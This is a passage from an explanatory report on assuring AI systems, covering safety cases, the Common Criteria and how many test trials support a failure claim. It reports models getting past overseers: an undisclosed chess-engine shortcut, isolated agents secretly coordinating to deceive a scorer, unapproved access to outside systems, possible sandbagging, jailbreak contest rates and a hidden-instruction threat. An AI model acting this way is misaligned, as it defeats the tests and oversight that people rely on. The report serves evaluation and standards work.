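ISO and IEC addressed the mismatch in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. The report divides AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can handle with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate method is known. It also considers how the model is used, since a model that makes the safety decision needs much stronger evidence than one that can't affect it. Because a technical report contains no requirements, ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply them.

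In the meantime, engineers can keep the learned model out of the safety function. For example, a model can steer a warehouse robot while a conventional device with its own SIL cuts the power if someone steps too close. The payment gateway plays a similar role for payments. This works when a simple device can detect the danger, but no such device can detect whether a chatbot's chemistry lesson is helping someone make a weapon.

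### Frontier developers set their own levels

Feakins and colleagues compare SILs with the levels that frontier developers define in their safety policies, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. However, an industry standard usually defines a SIL, while each developer defines its own levels. A SIL limits how often a system may fail, whereas a developer's level describes what a model can do.

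In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists commitments that these policies share. They include halting development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and testing models in ways that don't underestimate their capabilities. METR also notes that each policy is unique. A customer therefore can't assume that "high" risk means the same thing at two companies.

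OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is an example. A model reaches it if, once suitably equipped, it can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model was the first to reach this threshold. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged that Astra had reached it. OpenAI says that under its 2025 policy, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

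The Astra designation required stronger safeguards, so the decision is some evidence that a company will apply its own threshold when doing so is inconvenient. But the company could also change the threshold. Two weeks before the decision, eWeek reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test.

### What Brussels and California added

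The European Union and California have made such frameworks a matter of law without setting most of the thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. A company that signs the chapter writes a framework, defines measurable tiers of risk, and explains why it considers a given tier acceptable. It must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. For each new model, it also sends the Commission's AI Office a report, close to a safety case, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

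Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The AI Act still applies to a company that doesn't sign, but the company has to show compliance in another way.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Developers decide which capabilities would create that risk and which safeguards are enough. They can also relax their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

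OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both sets of rules in one document. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation and that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. It is unclear whether California could penalise the company for abandoning those practices.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

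OpenAI has also begun to require safety arguments for its own training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

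*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, summarises OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The safety case has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company confines the model, and how it monitors the run. A member of another team then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company is to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

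At that stage, OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally. In its 18 November statement, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release.

The frontier AI arrangements differ most in who can reject the argument.

| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who may reject the argument |
|---|---|---|
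| Developer's own framework | The developer | Usually its management, with some oversight from the board |
| EU code of practice | The developer, which has to justify it | The developer before release. The AI Office can later demand changes or withdrawal, and the Commission can impose fines |
| SB 53 | The law defines catastrophic harm, and the developer sets the capability thresholds | No official approves the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
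| OpenAI's training safety cases | OpenAI | Any of the senior leaders who review the case |

None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop work from starting until it accepts the safety argument, as Britain's offshore regulator can. OpenAI's veto comes early enough, but the people who hold it work for OpenAI, which has an interest in the model.

### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them argue towards a conclusion they have already chosen. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. It should have identified the danger that fuel could leak onto a hot pipe and catch fire. This happened to a Nimrod over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died.

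BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to passages in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he found that the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

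In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Nimrod safety case left 40 per cent of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. It did not address the lack of fire suppression in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together. The crews and engineers who used the aircraft had no part in preparing the safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

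He also described wider faults in military safety cases. The cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and consultants made them long to justify their invoices. Auditors checked the process but not the substance, so they could give the Nimrod safety case a good report.

The independent adviser, QinetiQ, didn't prevent any of this. The inquiry found that it had supported BAE's work without reading the reports. An independent reviewer has one less reason to overlook a problem, but also needs the time, the skill and the duty to look for it.

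### Is the method at fault?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is, and they will look for different evidence if they have to show how it could kill somebody.

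In *The Next Accident Awaits*, an exchange on an engineering mailing list, Leveson (2014) also worried that industries were adopting goals before engineers had the techniques to determine whether systems met them. "Review will not solve the problem when our analysis methods are inadequate," she wrote. Engineers still lack adequate methods for checking some of the most important claims about frontier AI, such as the claim that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive.

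Defenders of safety cases concede part of the argument. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at the University of York, deny that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) go further in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calling the construction of a safety case an example of motivated reasoning. They accept that developers will build the strongest argument they can, and propose countering this with a separate, systematic search for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail).

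Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable. He recommended short "risk cases", which the armed services and their regulator would write themselves with a major role for front-line staff. He intended the new name to stop authors from assuming at the outset that a system was safe. Defence Equipment & Support notes that the Ministry of Defence created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, but according to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry reviewed and rejected the risk-case method.

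Feakins and colleagues find a related fault in AI safety cases, which mostly justify a finished model at release. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with tests before release only part of the evidence. An AI developer that starts the argument early can still change the training data or the design when it finds a weak link, but one that starts a week before launch can mostly change only the wording. Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* also offers a method meant to counter confirmation bias, late assurance and empty paperwork.

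### Reviewers who try to prove the system unsafe

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), a team of outside reviewers, tried Leveson's approach on a frontier model in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They set out to show that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe to deploy. Google DeepMind had published a case that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an understanding of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

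Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They soon found that "severe harm" had no definition, so they wrote their own, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The top claim therefore lacked both a threshold and a clear scope, as the claim in the payment example would without the €60,000 and the company's name.

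Next they disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

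The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a full counter-example. Both incidents were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was writing about a model that acts deliberately. The CrowdStrike case still weakens the argument, because if normal oversight can miss an accident on that scale, it might also miss deliberate harm by a model with only modest stealth.

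The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also developed counter-cases, structured arguments that the evidence was inadequate. One was that nobody had ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model. Another was that product tests can't justify a high-risk deployment without evidence about how the company develops and oversees its models.

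It was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had written it as research, and the reviewers applied the stricter standard for release decisions. Their verdict may therefore be harsh for a research paper, but it is a fair test of whether such an argument could support a release. They praised the company for publishing the document, which made their critique possible.

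This kind of review is slow for the AI industry. It took three months, nearly as long as the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues gave as the typical gap between major models, and allowed only one round of criticism. With closer contact, the reviewers could have returned the case in the first weeks and asked for the missing definitions. A standard could save the same time by requiring a defined harm, a description of the system and its users, and the author's own list of weak points before the review starts.

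OpenAI's dissent report is faster because its author already works there, but an employee may hesitate to block a run that the whole company is waiting for. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

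Even with full access, a reviewer can't supply a method of proof that nobody has invented, as Leveson pointed out in 2014. The reviewer can reject the claim, and the developer can then make a narrower one, for example that the model will be used only inside a sealed network and on tasks that people check. The narrower claim would help only if somebody had the authority to hold the developer to that use.

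## How the Common Criteria separated security needs from products

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, lets customers state their needs in a document that names no product. Each vendor then explains in a second document how its product meets those needs. In a safety case, by contrast, the developer usually chooses the claim it defends.

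The standard grew out of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's rules for secure computers. In the 1990s officials merged these rules with European and Canadian ones so that vendors would not have to meet different rules in each country, according to GCN (2007), a magazine about government computing.

### One document for the need, another for the product

The CCMB is the board that maintains the standard. Its *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) defines the customer's document, called a protection profile, as an "implementation-independent statement of security needs" for a type of product. The vendor's document, called a security target, is "implementation-dependent" and applies to one product.

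Payment terminals, which read a shopper's bank card and PIN, show how the two documents fit together. APACS, the trade association of British banks, published a protection profile for these terminals in 2003. A profile first sets out the threats, the customer's security policies and the assumptions about where people will use the product. One threat to a terminal is that a criminal could hide a recording device in it.

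The profile then sets two kinds of requirement. Functional requirements state what the product must do. For example, *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) quotes the APACS requirement that the terminal "shall resist physical attacks based on addition of any PIN tapping device". Assurance requirements state what evidence the vendor must supply and how an evaluator must examine it.

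The APACS requirement leaves the design open. Drimer and colleagues, computer scientists at Cambridge, took apart two widely used terminals and found quite different protection in each. The Ingenico i3300 had a switch that tripped when someone opened the case, and a mesh of fine wires to detect drilling. The Dione Xtreme had a welded case, with its keypad and processor set together in a solid compound.

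The Ingenico terminal passed an evaluation against the APACS profile, and both terminals passed a separate evaluation for Visa. Visa gave makers four ways to comply, such as making it cost more than $25,000, or take more than ten hours, to insert a PIN-stealing device. APACS wanted terminals to detect such devices "with a high probability", which has no number and would fail ISO's rule that requirements be verifiable. Visa set numerical thresholds, but an evaluator has to estimate the cost of attacks that perhaps nobody has tried yet.

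### From the laboratory to other countries

GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, describes how evaluation worked in the United States. A terminal would have gone through these steps:

1. The vendor writes a security target. It can claim that the terminal conforms to a protection profile, but it doesn't have to use one.
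2. The vendor chooses one of ten accredited commercial laboratories and negotiates the price. The laboratory studies the documents, tests the terminal against the security target and writes a confidential report.
3. A certifying body, in this case a team at the National Security Agency, checks the laboratory's work. It then publishes its own shorter report and issues a certificate.
4. Government buyers choose from a public list of certified products. From July 2002, US agencies generally had to buy evaluated products for systems that handle classified or intelligence work.
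5. Other countries accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation. By February 2006, 22 countries had agreed to do this for the lower four of the standard's seven levels, although only nine of them issued certificates.

This chain covers most of the questions about accountability. The vendor is accountable to a laboratory and a government body for the claims in its security target, and is judged on evidence that the standard specifies. A vendor that fails loses access to customers who are allowed to buy only certified products.

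### What the seven levels measure

The standard's evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7. Each is a package of assurance requirements that determines how closely an evaluator examines the product. In the table, "formal" means written in mathematical notation, and "semiformal" means written in a structured notation with defined terms.

| Level | Focus | What the evaluation involves |
|---|---|---|
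| EAL1 | Functions | Independent tests against a specification, and a check of the user guidance |
| EAL2 | Structure | Design information and test results from the developer |
| EAL3 | Development method | Spot checks of the developer's tests, and evidence that it looked for obvious weaknesses |
| EAL4 | Method and design | An independent search for obvious weaknesses |
| EAL5 | Semiformal design | A search that has to show resistance to moderately capable attackers |
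| EAL6 | Semiformal, verified design | A search that has to show resistance to highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | Formal design | Independent confirmation of all the developer's test results |

A higher level means that someone has checked the vendor's claims more thoroughly. It doesn't mean that the product is more secure, though buyers often assume so. Suppose one terminal has an EAL4 certificate and claims to protect only the bank's encryption keys, while another has an EAL2 certificate and claims to protect the keys, the PIN and the card details. A shopper might well be safer with the second terminal.

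A vendor can narrow its claims by leaving something valuable out of the security target, as in this example, or by assuming a friendly setting. GAO mentions a protection profile that covered only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach a system's security. Microsoft's Windows 2000 held an EAL4 certificate based on that profile, so the certificate was little evidence of how the system would withstand determined attackers on the internet.

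A vendor could also narrow its claims after the evaluation began. GAO reported that if the laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. A terminal with a faulty wireless link could then earn a certificate that didn't cover the link. The US committee that required agencies to buy evaluated products warned that being on the list did not make a product secure, and encouraged agencies to read the security target before buying.

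### A paperclip and a $25,000 threshold

Drimer and colleagues bought their terminals online for less than $20 each. At the time, the terminal sent the PIN to a British bank card, and the card sent its details to the terminal, both unencrypted. A criminal who intercepted both could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and use it to withdraw cash in countries without chip readers.

Anyone in the shop could open the expansion card compartment at the back of the Ingenico terminal. A bent paperclip pushed through a hole inside the compartment reached the wire that carried the card data. For the Dione terminal, the researchers drilled a hole 0.8 millimetres wide and inserted a needle. With practice, either attack took minutes. They repeated the attack in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the owner's consent, and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the terminal's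 tamper detection.

Most of the individual protections worked as intended. The designers had protected the banks' and shops' secrets well but had left the shopper's data exposed. Drimer and colleagues blame the incentives. The banks' own association wrote the profile, and when customers reported fraud, banks routinely accused them of carelessness or even complicity.

The researchers asked how the terminals had passed. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency and a certifying body, replied that the Ingenico terminal had been "evaluated" under the Common Criteria but never "certified". APACS had approved it based on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. No certifying body had checked the laboratory's work, yet GCHQ did not object to the label "Common Criteria Evaluated", which few shopkeepers would have known to distrust. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective, saying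 that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. It kept the terminals in use.

The study shows how badly an evaluation can go wrong when the vendor pays the laboratory and no public body reads the report. Neither terminal had a Common Criteria certificate, so the study isn't evidence that the full process fails.

The requirement may also have been impossible to meet. The researchers described, but had not built, a thin circuit that a criminal could slide into the card slot to read the data. They doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could prevent this. Cards that could receive the PIN in encrypted form would have protected it, but the banks saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts by issuing simpler ones. A profile for terminals couldn't require better cards, so it made the terminal responsible for a weakness in the wider payment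 system.

Drimer and colleagues proposed that certifying bodies pay outsiders $10,000 for each flaw they find in a product evaluated at EAL3, and $100,000 at EAL4. Certifying bodies would then lose money if the laboratories they supervised were careless.

### Slow, expensive and never measured

Even when every step took place, the process was slow. Vendors spent about six months on average preparing documents before any testing began, laboratory officials told GAO. The printed report charts evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4 on scales that extend to $350,000 and 25 months. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture notes, gives these ranges:

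| Level | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| EAL4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |

Vendors told GCN that security products were well into their life cycles, or even obsolete, before a laboratory could evaluate them. Of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, 10 said the versions on the list were out of date, and 7 said the list lacked products they needed. The certifying body was also short of staff. It lost about ten validators, who check the laboratories' work, in the 2005 financial year, and training a replacement took one to two years.

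Fifteen of the 18 agencies reported benefits from the evaluations, and officials said that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Jean Schaffer, then director of the US scheme, said in a talk that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30 per cent of products and that every product evaluated so far had been approved, according to a news report Shostack quotes in *Common Criteria*. A perfect pass rate means little if vendors can fix or exclude whatever fails, but removing exploitable flaws is a real gain.

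Nobody knows whether that gain justified the cost. GAO found that the scheme had never measured its effectiveness, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. GAO recommended collecting data on flaws and fixes, and the Defense Department agreed. GAO later closed the recommendation as "not implemented", after the department said staff on a tight budget had concentrated on redesigning their checks and charging vendors fees.

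Critics were harsher. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told GCN, "You are testing the paperwork." This was an exaggeration, because the laboratories also tested products, but their checks were often shallow. GCN reported that laboratories evaluated the vast majority of products at EAL4 or below. Even at EAL4, the independent search for weaknesses covered only obvious ones.

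Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told GCN that vendors who didn't get what they wanted from one evaluator went to another. Outsiders couldn't repeat an evaluation because the evidence was secret, so they couldn't tell which laboratories were lenient. Shapiro wanted vendors to publish the evidence, including source code, which most of them would have refused to do.

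### Shared profiles with prescribed tests

Governments responded by giving vendors and laboratories less freedom. The US scheme stopped accepting security targets that vendors wrote entirely for themselves and began requiring an approved protection profile. In 2014 the countries that recognise each other's certificates limited recognition to EAL2, except for products that follow a profile those countries developed together.

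The 2022 edition of the standard incorporates this approach. CCMB defines three ways for a security target to conform to a profile, and the author of the profile chooses which to allow:

- **Demonstrable conformance:** the vendor may solve the security problem differently if its solution is equivalent or more restrictive.
- **Strict conformance:** the vendor must include every requirement in the profile and may add others.
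- **Exact conformance:** the vendor may use only requirements from the profile.

Demonstrable conformance resembles the words "or equivalent" in European procurement law. Exact conformance, the new type, is used with prescribed evaluation activities, which tell the evaluator how to check each requirement. For a payment terminal, one such activity might read: "The evaluator shall insert a 0.5-millimetre steel probe into every opening that shop staff can reach, and shall record whether it touches the card's data line."

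Two laboratories that follow this instruction should get the same result, so the vendor gains less by shopping around for a laboratory. The test would have caught the paperclip attack but missed the needle attack, which went through a newly drilled hole.

Vendors lose some flexibility under exact conformance. If a terminal has an extra defence that the profile doesn't include, its maker can't have that defence evaluated, and the terminal looks no better in the evaluation results than a rival without it. A profile can restore some choice by offering optional requirements and lists of alternatives. A new kind of product may have to wait until a committee has written a profile for it.

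The standard still permits the looser approach, but CCMB warns that combining this flexibility with unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results". It advises buyers to check which properties an evaluation covered.

### The European scheme

The standard is still being revised. ISO (2026) lists a fifth edition of its first part, published in May. Even experienced users need help with the text, and CCMB (2025) has issued 263 pages of corrections and interpretations for the 2022 edition.

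Much Common Criteria certification now takes place in Europe, where the EU has replaced national schemes with a common one, the EUCC. Digital Watch's *European Commission launches EU cybersecurity certification scheme for ICT products* cites an estimate of about 350 Common Criteria certificates a year, more than 60 per cent of them from the EU. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *One year of EUCC*, by atsec, a company that evaluates and certifies products, reports that the national schemes had to stop issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026.

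In August 2026, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed 74 certificates. Many cover smart cards and security chips, including those in passports. These products suit the method because they do a few well-defined jobs and change slowly.

The EUCC has two levels of its own, "substantial" and "high", which depend mainly on how capable an attacker the evaluator must imitate. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* describes a certificate at the "substantial" level, with an EAL2 package, for version 8.7.1 of a file-erasing program. A buyer who installs a later version can't assume the certificate covers it.

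The EU has tried to make certificates last longer as products change. While a certificate is valid, the product is monitored and the vendor must deal with newly discovered weaknesses. A December 2025 amendment, which ENISA summarises, revised the rules on certifying a series of products and on keeping a certificate valid when a product changes.

### What would work for AI?

AI buyers could separate needs from products in the same way. A group of hospitals could write a protection profile for agents that read patient records. The profile would list as one threat a document with hidden instructions that make the agent send records to an outsider. Each developer would then explain in a security target how its agent prevents this, and the hospitals could compare the claims before looking at any certificate.

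They would have to watch for narrow claims. A developer could have its agent evaluated without a web browser, through which many hidden instructions would arrive, and then sell it with one. Researchers have proposed assurance levels for AI audits too, and buyers could misread those levels as they misread EALs.

The harder problem is that a Common Criteria evaluation needs a fixed version of the product. Gomez and colleagues cite a typical gap of 110 days between major AI models, and an EAL2 evaluation of four to six months would outlast it. Three to six successors could appear during an EAL4 evaluation of one to two years. Hospitals would have to choose between an outdated certified model and a current uncertified one, as the US agencies did with other software.

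The US scheme allowed vendors to submit only the changes in a new version. This works if engineers can show that changing one part of a program doesn't affect the rest, which they usually can't do for a retrained model. The hospital can also change the agent's behaviour without changing the model, by rewriting its instructions or connecting it to the email system. An AI scheme would therefore have to specify which changes invalidate a certificate and who must report them.

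The model itself could not reach EAL5 or above, because evaluators at those levels rely on a semiformal or formal description of the design, which a learned model lacks.

Conventional software around the model, such as the payment gateway in the earlier safety case, is much easier to evaluate. GAO noted that evaluators may have less to examine when a few modules perform all of a product's security functions. A company could therefore have the gateway certified once and keep the certificate when it changes models.

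As with the payment terminals, such a certificate would cover only one part of the system. A certified gateway can limit how much an agent pays out, but it can't stop the agent from giving a supplier false information. To check for that, the company would need tests of the model that it can repeat for every new version.

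## Testing different AI systems against the same requirement

A buyer can use a repeatable test of the payment agent to compare suppliers only if a second laboratory would get the same result as the first. Two laboratories testing ISO's table only have to agree on the load, its position and how long it stays there, but to test an AI system they have to agree on five things.

| What to fix | For the payment agent | Why it is hard for many AI tests |
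|---|---|---|
| Property | No payment instruction reaches the bank more than 10 seconds after a stop order | Words such as "cheating" have several reasonable meanings |
| Test conditions | The simulated bank, the open invoices, and the agent's tools and settings | Models from different vendors work best with different software and settings |
| Sampling rule | How many trials, drawn from which situations | Nobody has a list of every situation an agent will meet |
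| Scoring rule | The times in the bank's log | A person or another model often has to judge what the agent did |
| Pass mark | No late payment in 3,000 trials | People disagree about how much failure is tolerable |

The payment agent is an easy case because a clock does the scoring.

### What counts as cheating?

Testers often want to know whether an agent cheats, but they define cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. NIST has studied "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. If no rule mentions websites, an agent that looks up the answer on one has cheated by NIST's definition but perhaps not by UK AISI's. Two laboratories could therefore publish different cheating rates for the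 same agent without either making a mistake.

A small chess experiment shows how much it matters to define the ability being tested. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that he was testing its ability to beat a chess program. In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess engine it found on the computer and did not disclose this. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning. In five further attempts, Astra did not use the engine, and lost.

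Five attempts is a small sample. A model that cheated 45 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of not cheating in any of them. But a model with that rate would almost never cheat 20 times in a row, so the definition clearly changed the result. Without the definition, the test partly measured how Astra interpreted an ambiguous phrase, which another vendor's model might interpret differently.

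### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the payment agent stops too late in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees *n* clean trials wants the largest failure rate that would still give such a run 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

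To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 stop orders, the tester needs 3/*n* = 0.001, or 3,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, they would take 100 hours on one simulated bank. In the earlier example of the bank's customer-service agent, the 1,000 scripted attempts to extract a customer record would support only a claim of at most three leaks in 1,000 attempts.

Testing soon becomes impractical for rarer failures. At SIL 3 in IEC 61508, a safety system in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a failure, which is more than 3,400 years for a single system.

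A pass mark of no failures can also reject good products. An agent that fails once in 10,000 trials has a tenth of the failure rate the requirement allows, but it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A standard could reduce that risk by also accepting one failure in a longer test. One failure in about 4,750 trials supports the same claim as none in 3,000.

The supplier has to choose between the two before the test starts, and report every run. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If its supplier can run the whole test 14 times without reporting every run, the chance of getting at least one failure-free run to show customers rises to 51 per cent.

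### Why 3,000 trials can count for fewer

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but AI tests often repeat the same few situations. Suppose a laboratory gets its 3,000 trials by running 100 situations 30 times each. If the agent reacts the same way each time it meets a given situation, the laboratory has only 100 independent results, which support a failure rate of at most 3 per cent.

Most agents don't get the same result every time they repeat a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models that each tried 79 hacking exercises ten times. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the exercises, and the other did so on 39. Repeating a test therefore adds some information, but less than testing new situations would.

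Agents can also influence one another's results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. If one agent shares a trick with the rest, a thousand results may reflect a single discovery.

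Attackers are a bigger problem, because the bound applies only to situations like those in the sample, and attackers look for situations the sample missed. In November 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran a public competition in which people tried to get past models' safeguards. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 attempts on the most resistant model would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

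Some people's attacks are also more dangerous than others'. All 157,308 successful attacks came from 1,179 of the 4,508 participants. A laboratory that hires ten testers of average skill will probably rate the same model as safer than a laboratory that hires ten of those 1,179 would. A standard for resistance to attack must therefore specify the attackers' skill, time and tools, much as Visa did for payment terminals with its figures of $25,000 and ten hours.

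A model update weakens the evidence because the 3,000 trials tested the old version. A retest of 300 trials without a failure supports a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, ten times the 0.1 per cent in the original claim. Both figures also assume that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, which is not true of some models.

### One model, two scores

A test harness is the set of prompts, tools and software used to run a test on a model. The clearest evidence of how much the harness matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzles in which the model has to work out the goal for itself. The puzzles measure ability rather than safety, but a safety test of an agent needs the same kind of harness.

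ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test harnesses. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
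| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the perfect score required a special setup.

A system's settings can also affect its score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. The medium setting cost more, about $48,000 against $26,000, because the model needed more moves to solve the puzzles. On the adapted harness, the scores at these two settings were almost the same.

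OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing conversations tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a puzzle game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

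OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument was reasonable. A harness that treats every model identically can still put one at a disadvantage by switching off a feature that the model's customers use. Using a separate harness for each vendor makes it hard to tell a better model from a better harness. It also favours large vendors, which can afford engineers to adapt the software.

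A safety standard can choose the test harness according to the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous skill, the tester should use the harness that gets the best performance from the model. If these puzzles had measured such a skill, a tester using only the standard harness would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra by 37 percentage points. If the claim is that a product's safeguards work, the tester should use the harness that customers get. In either case, the result should identify the harness and its settings. Also publishing a score from a common harness, as ARC Prize does, gives buyers a basis for comparison.

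### Governments test the same models together

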